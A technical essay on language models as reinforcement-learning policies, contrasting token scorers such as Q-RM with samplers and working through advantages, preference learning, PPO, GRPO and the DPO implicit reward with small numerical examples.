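# Discriminative and generative policies in language models: scoring a given action and sampling one

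## Language models as policies, and the numbers reinforcement learning attaches to actions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It takes the text so far as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its choices, a policy is a rule that maps situations to probabilities of actions, so a language model is already a policy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, call it a generative policy and contrast it with a discriminative policy, which takes the text and one candidate token as input and returns a score for that token. The distinction reflects an older question about whether a model's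 own probabilities can serve as ratings of what it writes or whether a separately trained function should do the rating.

### Text generation as a decision process

Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" and the model answers "12 + 5 = 17". The *state* is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The *action* is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary that typically has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The *transition* to the next state adds the chosen token to the end of the text, so it involves no chance. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, which here includes six actions ("12", "+", "5", "=", "17" and an invisible end marker).

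A *reward* is a number attached to an action. In text generation it usually arrives only at the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) assigns the end marker a reward of $R(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the finished answer, and assigns every other token zero. Many reinforcement-learning problems also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. Because answers are finite, researchers set that factor to 1, so the final reward counts in full. *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out the same process, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) had already described the transition as deterministic.

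Some methods treat the whole answer as a single action, with the prompt as the only state. For agents that browse the web or run programs, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts one full turn as an action. The next state is then no longer predictable, because it includes whatever the web page or program returns.

### Logits, the softmax and the probability of a whole answer

The last layer of the network produces one unnormalised number per token, its *logit* $z(s,a)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

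$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp z(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp z(s,a')}$$

The sum in the denominator, called the *normaliser* or partition function, runs over the entire vocabulary, so the probability of one token depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose only two first tokens are plausible, "12" with a logit of 1.1 and "3" with a logit of 0. Their exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the normaliser is about 4 and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Logits of 11.1 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit in a state multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they subtract the largest logit before exponentiating to prevent overflow.

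The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The formula does not assume that the tokens are independent. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and each factor is conditioned on the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Suppose the toy model always continues "12" with "+ 5 =", then writes "17" with probability 0.8 and "16" with probability 0.2, and then stops. The whole correct answer has probability 0.75 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

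The product of 500 token probabilities of 0.9 each is only about $10^{-23}$, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Han and Hu also point out that sampling produces an answer one token at a time, whereas a single pass of the network gives the probability of every token in an existing answer.

### Return, value, Q-function and advantage

Suppose also that answers beginning with "3" usually go wrong, as in "3 × 9 = 27", but reach the correct final answer one time in five. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Below, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the ways the model might continue.

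| Quantity | Formula | In the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi(a\mid s)$ | "12" has probability 0.75 as the first token |
| Return | $G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_{T-1}$ | 1 if the answer ends in 17, otherwise 0 |
| Q-function | $Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a]$ | 0.8 after choosing "12", 0.2 after choosing "3" |
| Value | $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$ | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 at the prompt |
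| Advantage | $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ | +0.15 for "12", −0.45 for "3" |

The *reward* for writing "12" is zero, while its Q-value is 0.8. In the literature, "token-level reward" often means an estimate of a Q-value or an advantage. Q-values also depend on the model that finishes the answer (hence the superscript $\pi$). Under a model that always got 12 + 5 right, the same "12" would have a Q-value of 1. $Q^*$ and $V^*$ denote the values under the best possible policy.

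A logit and a Q-value are each a single number for one token in one state. The logit helps determine how likely the model is to write the token, while the Q-value measures the total reward expected from writing it and continuing from there. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards the policy for staying random, connects the two.

Because transitions are deterministic, the advantage reduces to a difference between neighbouring states, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use it:

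$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The advantages along "12 + 5 = 17" are 0.15, 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.35, which is the final reward minus the value at the prompt. The three middle tokens have zero advantage because they were certain once "12" had been generated.

### Learning a reward from preferences

A program can check whether an answer ends in 17. Nothing comparable exists for a letter of condolence, so developers collect *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into a probability for that label,

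$$P(y^w\succ y^l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

with $y^w$ the preferred answer and $y^l$ the other. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)$. If the reward model gives both answers the same number, it predicts a coin toss and the loss is 0.69. A lead of one point for the preferred answer lowers the loss to 0.31, and a one-point lead for the wrong answer raises it to 1.31. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing.

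The reward $r$ is usually the output of an explicit reward model, a language model with an added layer that returns one number for an answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies the same kind of loss to the policy itself. Chen and colleagues average token rewards over the answer's length to get $r$, so that length alone does not raise it. In every version, the label covers two complete texts and does not mark where the losing answer went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore treats preference learning as an extension of outcome supervision, in which the learner receives only the total reward of a trajectory.

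### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples answers from the current policy and follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more probable. The bracket in front sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, such as the average reward on that prompt, used to reduce noise. Han and Hu show that it leaves the expected update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled answer. Replacing the shared bracket with each token's own advantage also preserves the expected update.

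*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second network to estimate $V$ so that each token gets its own advantage. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, to remove the incentive for large changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer.

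In the toy model, a large group has a mean reward of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. For the wrong answer "12 + 5 = 16", GRPO assigns −1.36 to all six tokens, including "12", which was the better opening. The true advantages are +0.15 for "12", −0.8 for "16" and zero for the other tokens. Four in five answers that begin with "12" end correctly, and in those "12" receives +0.73. Its average over many samples is therefore +0.31, which is its true advantage divided by the standard deviation. Assigning equal credit to every token gets the direction right on average, but it requires more samples than using the true advantages.

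### Outcome, process and token-level rewards

As answers grow, one number at the end has to account for more sampled tokens. This is the *credit assignment problem*, and it becomes serious in long answers. Zhang puts a typical answer at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems; an agent's trajectory routinely passes 100,000. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a five-step solution that has an error in step three. Training on the outcome alone may penalise all five steps.

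An *outcome reward* gives one number per answer, a *process reward* one per reasoning step and a *token-level reward* one per token. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the first two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained an outcome model on whether the final answer was right. For the process model, people labeled individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Supervision stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information the process model got from a wrong solution was the location of that mistake. On 234 recent exam questions, the process model's pick from 100 sampled solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's pick.

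Those two models had different training sets, which makes them harder to compare. But the advantage held in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with labels from a large reward model instead of people. Step rewards also helped in training. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with process rewards beat GRPO with outcome rewards on two benchmarks.

Scoring individual tokens is harder than scoring steps. PPO updates the policy token by token, while outcome and process models score longer stretches of text, and Chen and colleagues blame this mismatch for unstable training. Finer human labels are expensive, and it is not obvious how a person would score a token such as an equals sign. The score should estimate how much a token changes the chance of eventual success, and for most of an answer that change is close to zero. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics by sampling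 continuations from successive points in a solution, and found that most reasoning steps had little or no advantage over the step before.

They then tested whether PPO's value network could find the steps that did matter. They calculated reference values by averaging 256 continuations from each step. For most of training, the network picked the best of five possible next steps at close to chance level, even though its explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was a healthy-looking 0.7 to 0.9. A network can evidently predict which problems will go well and still be nearly useless for choosing between two ways of continuing the same problem.

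When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the network with the average result of nine fresh continuations, training matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and in about two thirds of the time on one with 7 billion. Both models are small by current standards, and the finding may not carry over to larger ones. The method computes one advantage per step and assigns it to every token in that step. Computing a separate advantage for each token of a 23,000-token answer would require generating more than two billion tokens, if the continuations averaged half the length of the answer.

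Any function that can produce a number for each token in one pass is therefore appealing. Zhang cautions that value networks, process reward models and ratios between two policies' probabilities give only proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against what happens when the model continues from the point being scored.

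## A distribution over all actions and a score for one action

The discriminative policy of Chen and colleagues is one such function. Their Definition 3.1 describes a function $\phi$ that takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and outputs a logit $Z(s,a)$, which a softmax can convert into a probability:

$$\phi(s,a)=\frac{\exp Z(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Z(s,a')}$$

The paper that introduces the Q-function reward model (Q-RM) describes the discriminative policy $\phi$ as evaluating the reward of the one action it is given, whereas the generative policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ needs only the state. Q-RM follows the discriminative pattern and learns token scores from preference pairs.

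A distribution over actions can be computed from scores for all of them, and vice versa. The formula above is the same softmax used at the end of every language model, so computing $\phi$ for every action gives a distribution to sample from. Likewise, the logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a token is a score for that token. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to find the best possible $\phi$. They take the standard formula for the value of a policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, substitute $\phi$ for $\pi$, and require $\phi$ to sum to one over the actions in each state, which makes it a policy in the ordinary sense.

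### Three tokens and a constant

Suppose the prompt is again "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" and three first tokens are now plausible, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| First token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit plus 5 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 7 | 0.665 |
| "3" | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 6 | 0.245 |
| "5" | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 5 | 0.090 |

The normaliser is about 11.1 and its logarithm is 2.41, so each log-probability is the logit minus 2.41. This subtraction preserves the order of the tokens and the gaps between them, and removes only the logits' common level. Adding 5 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

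The overall level of the logits affects comparisons between states but not the ranking of tokens within one state. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 at the first token of an answer and 7, 6 and 5 at the second, the sampling probabilities are the same in both places, but the worst option at the second token scores higher than the best option at the first.

The Q-values in a state average to the value of that state, so their overall level is high when the answer is on track and low when it can no longer be rescued. Log-probabilities don't carry this information, because the probabilities sum to one in every state. Raw scores can therefore hold one more number per state than log-probabilities can, but whether that number is useful depends on the training.

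### Four questions

Scores and probabilities can be converted into each other, so the differences that matter are in how people build, train and use the network: what it takes as input, whether its outputs for a state sum to one, what training pushes those outputs towards, and what people do with them afterwards. Here, a *scorer* rates an action it is given, and a *sampler* draws one.

| Model | Input | Sums to one? | Training target | Use |
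|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained with PPO or GRPO | Text so far | Yes | Predict human text, then earn reward | Drawing tokens |
| Language model trained with DPO | Text so far | Yes | Make preferred answers relatively more probable | Drawing tokens; its probabilities can also serve as rewards |
| Explicit reward model | Prompt and finished answer | No | Give preferred answers a higher number | Rating answers |
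| Q-RM | Text so far and one token | No | Give preferred answers a higher average token score | Rating tokens that another model drew |

The DPO row is the hardest to classify because DPO trains a model with the input and output of a generative policy but uses the training data and loss of a reward model.

Chen and colleagues base their case for a separate function on the training target. A policy can confidently give a high probability to a wrong token. If the same numbers must both predict and rate text, the two aims can conflict and make the ratings worse. This is an empirical claim that a definition cannot settle.

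### One output per action, or the action as input

The choice of whether to give a network the action as input predates language models. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven video games from the screen image alone. The network had to represent a Q-function, which depends on a state and an action. Some earlier systems took both as input and therefore needed a separate pass for each action. Mnih and colleagues fed in only the last four frames and gave the network one output per action, so a single pass returned all the Q-values. This took little computation because each game had only 4 to 18 valid actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this design, using a network with six outputs for six actions. The program takes the action with the largest output unless it is exploring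 at random.

The deep Q-network has the same kind of input as a generative policy and an output of the same shape, but its outputs estimate future reward and do not sum to one. Classifying policies by input alone would miss this difference. *Back to Basics* (2018), which tests other methods on Atari games, distinguishes policies by output. A deep Q-network's policy selects the action with the largest Q-value, while policy-gradient methods train a network to output a distribution over actions.

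One output per action stops being practical when the actions are sentences. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, worked with text games in which the player gets a description of a scene and a short list of things to do, such as "Look up". The list changes at every step, and nobody knows in advance all the sentences a game might offer. He and colleagues compared three kinds of network:

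- The "max-action" network took the description and the whole list together and had one output for each slot on the list.
- The "per-action" network took the description and a single action and returned one Q-value.
- Their own design used one network to turn the description into a vector and another to do the same for the action. The inner product of the two vectors was the Q-value.

With two hidden layers of 100 units, the average final reward in the game "Saving John" was 7.1 for max-action, 7.9 for per-action and 18.7 for the two-vector design. In the larger "Machine of Death", the figures were 5.2, 3.4 and 11.2, compared with 16.0 for experienced human players. Processing the description and the action separately made a large difference in these games. Whether the action was an input or an output slot made little difference, since max-action and per-action had similar rewards and each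 scored higher in one of the games.

The best-performing design resembles the last layer of a language model, where each logit is typically the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a stored vector for the token. He et al. computed each action's vector from its words instead of storing it, so the network could score sentences that never occurred in training. When two people paraphrased the actions in "Machine of Death", the average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5.

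This scorer also had to choose actions to play the game. He and colleagues multiplied the Q-values of the listed actions by a constant, applied a softmax, and drew an action from the resulting distribution. In one scene where passers-by look up in terror, "Look up" had a Q-value of 16.6 and walking on had −21.5. With the constant of 1 used for this game, walking on has a probability of about 3 in $10^{17}$. Turning the scorer into a sampler took only one line of arithmetic because the game listed the available actions and there were never more than nine.

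### The same choice for tokens

A token scorer can follow either pattern. In the first, the network takes the text before the token as input and produces a logit for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software looks up the logit of the token that was written. In the second, the input also includes the token itself, and a small added layer turns the hidden vector at that position (the network's internal summary of the text up to and including the token) into a single number.

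Rating an existing answer takes a similar amount of compute in both layouts, because a single pass covers every token. The vocabulary-sized output also contains scores for tokens that the model did not write, whereas the single-number layout needs a separate evaluation for each alternative, and there may be 128,000 of them.

Chen and colleagues say that computing the normaliser requires a full traversal of the action space at each step. If the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, that traversal is a sum over numbers it has already produced, but if it outputs a single number, the traversal would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Definition 3.1 fits both kinds of output, and Chen and colleagues do not say which one Q-RM has. They do report the largest logit and the entropy (a measure of randomness) at each position for models they used as starting points, and both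 quantities require outputs for the whole vocabulary. If Q-RM keeps that output layer, it is architecturally an ordinary language model with a different training target, and the difference in inputs that they stress is only notational.

Does the layout affect the quality of the scores? Liu, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Energy-based Language Models with Different Architectures and Training Methods*, provide a rare comparison, though for whole sentences. An energy-based language model gives each sentence $x$ a score $S(x)$ (minus its "energy") and takes the sentence's probability to be proportional to $\exp S(x)$. There is no softmax at the individual tokens. Two of their versions match the two layouts:

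$$S_{\text{SumTargetLogit}}(x)=\sum_i f(x_{<i})[x_i],\qquad S_{\text{Hidden2Scalar}}(x)=\mathrm{Linear}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{enc}(x)[i]\Big)$$

SumTargetLogit computes logits $f$ for the whole vocabulary at each position and adds up the logits of the actual next tokens. Hidden2Scalar adds up the hidden vectors of all the tokens and converts the total into one number. Liu and colleagues used the scores to help choose among candidate transcripts from a speech recogniser, and measured the percentage of wrong characters on two Chinese speech datasets. The three energy-based models below learned to distinguish real sentences from sentences generated by a second language model, which also improved during training.

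| Language model | AISHELL-1, same domain | AISHELL-1, other recogniser | WenetSpeech, internet | WenetSpeech, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.76 | 5.14 | 9.69 | 17.91 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, with softmax | 3.11 | 3.33 | 8.82 | 15.52 |
| SumTargetLogit | 3.25 | 3.40 | 9.03 | 16.02 |
| Hidden2Scalar | 3.11 | 3.34 | 8.98 | 15.69 |
| SumTokenLogit | 3.15 | 3.43 | 8.81 | 15.47 |

Hidden2Scalar made fewer errors than SumTargetLogit in every column. But Liu and colleagues built SumTargetLogit on GPT-2, which processes each token using only the text before it, and Hidden2Scalar on BERT, which uses the text on both sides. SumTokenLogit helps separate the effect of the base model from that of the output layout, since it combines BERT with a vocabulary-sized output. Hidden2Scalar did better than SumTokenLogit on AISHELL-1 and worse on WenetSpeech. Given these results, I would not expect the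 output layout alone to make much difference.

The GPT-2 version with the softmax beat the unnormalised version in all four columns, so dropping the normaliser does not by itself produce a better scorer. But the two versions also differed in training, and results from models of about 100 million parameters choosing between transcripts are weak evidence about rewards for long reasoning.

### Why nobody can list every answer

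At token level, the softmax in Definition 3.1 requires a sum over perhaps 128,000 terms. When the action is a whole answer, the sum has a term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{27}$ texts of just six tokens, the length of "12 + 5 = 17" with its end marker. Scoring them all at a billion per second would take more than 30 billion years.

A language model avoids the problem by choosing one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it needs only six softmaxes to sample a six-token answer and compute its exact probability. A model that scores finished answers doesn't divide the choice into steps. The usual reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, computes one number for a completion, often from the hidden vector at the end marker, and that number doesn't provide a way to choose the first token.

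Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained some of their energy-based models by maximum likelihood, which requires samples from the model itself. One of their methods used an ordinary language model to propose 256 sentences, and accepted or rejected each in turn by comparing its scores under both models with those of the last accepted sentence. The unknown normaliser cancels in that comparison. Even so, training was unstable and failed to converge on the larger dataset. The practical approach is to have a sampler write a few candidates and a scorer rate them, though each extra candidate requires more computation.

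### One training step with both models

Reinforcement learning uses the two models together. In the REINFORCE version by Chen and colleagues, the policy generates one answer to each prompt in a batch, and Q-RM scores every token. The software then subtracts the batch mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result to weight that token's gradient.

Suppose the sampler has the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the table above and draws "3", which had a probability of 0.245. The scorer receives the prompt and "3", but not "12" or "5", and its standardised score for "3" is −0.8.

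The update needs the gradient of $\log\pi(\text{"3"}\mid s)$. With respect to the sampler's logits, this is 1 minus the probability for the token drawn, and minus the probability for every other token:

$$(-0.665,\;+0.755,\;-0.090)$$

Multiplying by the score of −0.8 reverses the signs and gives (+0.532, −0.604, +0.072). Real training changes the logits indirectly, by changing the network's weights. Adjusting the logits directly with a step size of 0.5 would move them to about 2.27, 0.70 and 0.04. The probability of "3" would fall from 0.245 to 0.158, and that of "12" would rise from 0.665 to 0.760, although the scorer never rated "12".

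The rise comes from the sampler's normaliser, since probability taken from one token has to go to the others. The scorer doesn't need a normaliser here. It doesn't need to be differentiable either, because its output enters the update as a fixed number and its weights don't change. Developers can therefore use very different models for the two roles. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues paired a scorer built from a 70-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter sampler. However, token scores require both models to divide the text into the same tokens.

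The constant from the earlier example matters here too. If the scorer added 5 to every token's score in this state, and standardisation left that in place, "3" would get +4.2 and the update would make a poor token more likely. This error cancels over many draws, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but it adds noise to a single batch. Subtracting one mean for the whole batch does not remove differences in score level between states. The PPO version can remove them because it also subtracts a value network's estimate for each state. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preference training fixes scores relative to one another, and that using them as absolute returns risks errors at individual tokens.

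### Two namesakes

Machine learning already used "generative" and "discriminative" in another sense, familiar from Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan's comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression. A generative classifier learns the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of inputs and labels, then uses Bayes' rule to label a new input. A generative spam filter, for example, would learn what spam and ordinary mail each look like. A discriminative classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input, without modeling the input itself. In this older sense, a generative policy is discriminative at each step, because $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of an output conditional on an input. A generative reward model, which outputs its evaluation of an answer as text, is different from both a generative classifier and a generative policy.

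The other namesake is the "policy discriminator" of Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. It compares policies, whereas Chen and colleagues' function rates actions. The method, POLAR, trains a model to take a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer and return one number. Pre-training, which needs no human labels, teaches the model to return a higher number when both answers come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. Fine-tuning then uses sets of three answers that people have ranked. The best serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, a candidate gets a higher reward the closer the model judges it to be to a reference answer. With the 7-billion-parameter version as the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B's average over 20 benchmarks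 rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, compared with 49.6% under a conventional 72-billion-parameter reward model. Some of that advantage comes from having a reference answer. In a separate test on InternLM3-8B, a conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings led to an average of 59.7%, adding references raised it to 60.8%, and adding the pre-training raised it to 63.2%. By the four questions, POLAR scores whole answers and takes a reference as an extra input.

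## When a policy's probabilities are already scores

A sampler computes a log-probability for every token it writes. In a model trained only to predict text, the log-probability measures how typical the token is of that text. In a policy trained to the optimum by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, it equals the difference between the token's Q-value and the state's value, divided by a constant. Anyone who has such a policy can therefore use its log-probabilities as scores without training a second network. DPO relies on this equality, which is also the main theoretical reason to doubt that a separate scorer is necessary.

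### A bonus for staying random

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy needs no randomness: if one answer earns more than the rest, the policy should always write it. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted simulated robots to learn all the good ways of doing a task, so that they could explore better and adapt to new tasks later. They therefore added a bonus for *entropy*, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when the policy is certain of its next action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The objective becomes

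$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The bonus applies in every state the policy visits, so the objective also favors reaching states with several good actions.

To find the best policy, start at the last token of an answer, where there is no future to consider. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for finishing with $a$. The policy has to maximise

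$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Now define $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$ and $p(a)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$. The probabilities $p(a)$ sum to one, because $V$ is the logarithm of their normaliser, scaled by $\beta$. Replacing $Q(s,a)$ with $V(s)+\beta\log p(a)$ turns the quantity to be maximised into

$$V(s)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)}.$$

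The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $p$, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $p$, and it earns $V(s)$.

One token earlier, choosing $a$ earns the immediate reward plus whatever the best policy can earn from the next state $s'$:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

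The same argument then applies in this state, and in each earlier one back to the prompt. Taking the logarithm of the resulting policy gives the identity

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) credits this solution to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum causal entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues prove it for continuous actions and also cite Ziebart. The equation for $Q^*$ is called the *soft Bellman equation*. It is soft because the log-sum-exp in $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest Q-value as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

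The robots' actions were continuous, so the sum over actions became an integral, and Haarnoja and colleagues had to train a second network to sample from the policy that their Q-function defined. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so if its logits equal $Q^*/\beta$, sampling from its ordinary softmax is exactly sampling from the optimal policy.

### Two tokens and four answers

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens a and b, every answer has two tokens, and $\beta=1$. The reward arrives at the end: 2 for "aa", 0 for "ab" and 1 for either "ba" or "bb". Working backwards gives three values:

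$$V^*(\text{after a})=\log(e^2+e^0)=2.127$$
$$V^*(\text{after b})=\log(e^1+e^1)=1.693$$
$$V^*(\text{start})=\log(e^{2.127}+e^{1.693})=2.627$$

Every answer that starts with b earns exactly 1, but the value after b is 1.693 because it includes an entropy bonus of 0.693 for a free choice between two tokens. The first token earns no reward of its own, so each token's Q-value at the start is the value of the state it leads to. The log-probability of a is therefore 2.127 − 2.627 = −0.500, and that of b is 1.693 − 2.627 = −0.933.

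| Answer | Reward | Log-probability of first token | Log-probability of second token | Log-probability of answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | −0.500 | −0.127 | −0.627 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | −0.500 | −2.127 | −2.627 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | −0.933 | −0.693 | −1.627 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | −0.933 | −0.693 | −1.627 | 0.197 |

For "aa", the log-probability of −0.627 is the reward of 2 minus 2.627. Subtracting 2.627 from the other three rewards gives their log-probabilities too. This works for any reward and any length of answer, because the values of the intermediate states cancel when the token terms are added up:

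$$\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)\big]=R(x,y)-V^*(x).$$

The value after the end marker is zero, so only the value at the prompt $x$ remains. This value is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the log-probability of a whole answer recovers its reward up to a constant. The policy alone is therefore enough to rank the four answers and measure the gaps between their rewards.

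The entries in the token columns are advantages, not rewards. Each one compares a token with the alternatives in the same state. Both first tokens earn a reward of zero, but one has a score of −0.500 and the other −0.933. The second token of "ba" completes an answer worth 1, but its score of −0.693 is lower than the −0.500 of a first token that earned nothing.

Unlike ordinary advantages, which average to zero under the policy, these soft advantages average to the negative of the state's entropy bonus, and none of them can be positive.

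Applying a softmax to ordinary Q-values would produce a different policy. The best reward attainable is 2 after a and 1 after b, so the softmax assigns a probability of 0.731 to a. The maximum-entropy policy assigns it only 0.607, because b leaves two equally good endings open. The text-game players of He and colleagues chose their actions with a softmax over Q-values, so their log-probabilities would not add up to the game's reward in this way.

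### DPO and its implicit reward

Developers rarely want randomness for its own sake. They want a model that earns reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model they started from, so they replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from it. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ added to each token's reward, and the derivation above carries over. For a whole answer, Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, write the optimum as

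$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser over all possible answers. They point out that this form follows from the objective itself, whether the developer pursues it with PPO, GRPO or DPO. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

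Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. DPO therefore puts the log-ratios straight into the preference loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right).$$

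A training step runs the current policy and the frozen reference model over both answers, adds up the token log-probabilities, and adjusts the policy to widen the gap in favour of the preferred answer. Training uses no explicit reward model, and the policy generates no text during it. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*.

DPO's original derivation treats the whole answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it at token level, where the soft Bellman equation gives

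$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side summed over an answer is again the total reward minus the value at the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels when they are compared. The loss is therefore the same at token level, and the trained policy also gives a score for each token. A DPO-trained model used this way as a token-level reward model is called DPO-RM.

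In the two-token example, let the reference model choose between a and b with equal probability every time. The optimal policy stays the same, since all the answers have equal length and the reference model favours none of them. The implicit token rewards are then easier to read than the raw log-probabilities:

- In "aa" they are +0.19 and +0.57.
- In "ab" they are +0.19 and −1.43.
- In "ba" and "bb" they are −0.24 and 0.

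The second token after b gets a score of zero because the choice makes no difference there. In "ab", nearly all of the penalty falls on the second token, because the first was a good start. The optimal policy's probabilities show which token was the mistake, even though the preference labels never marked it.

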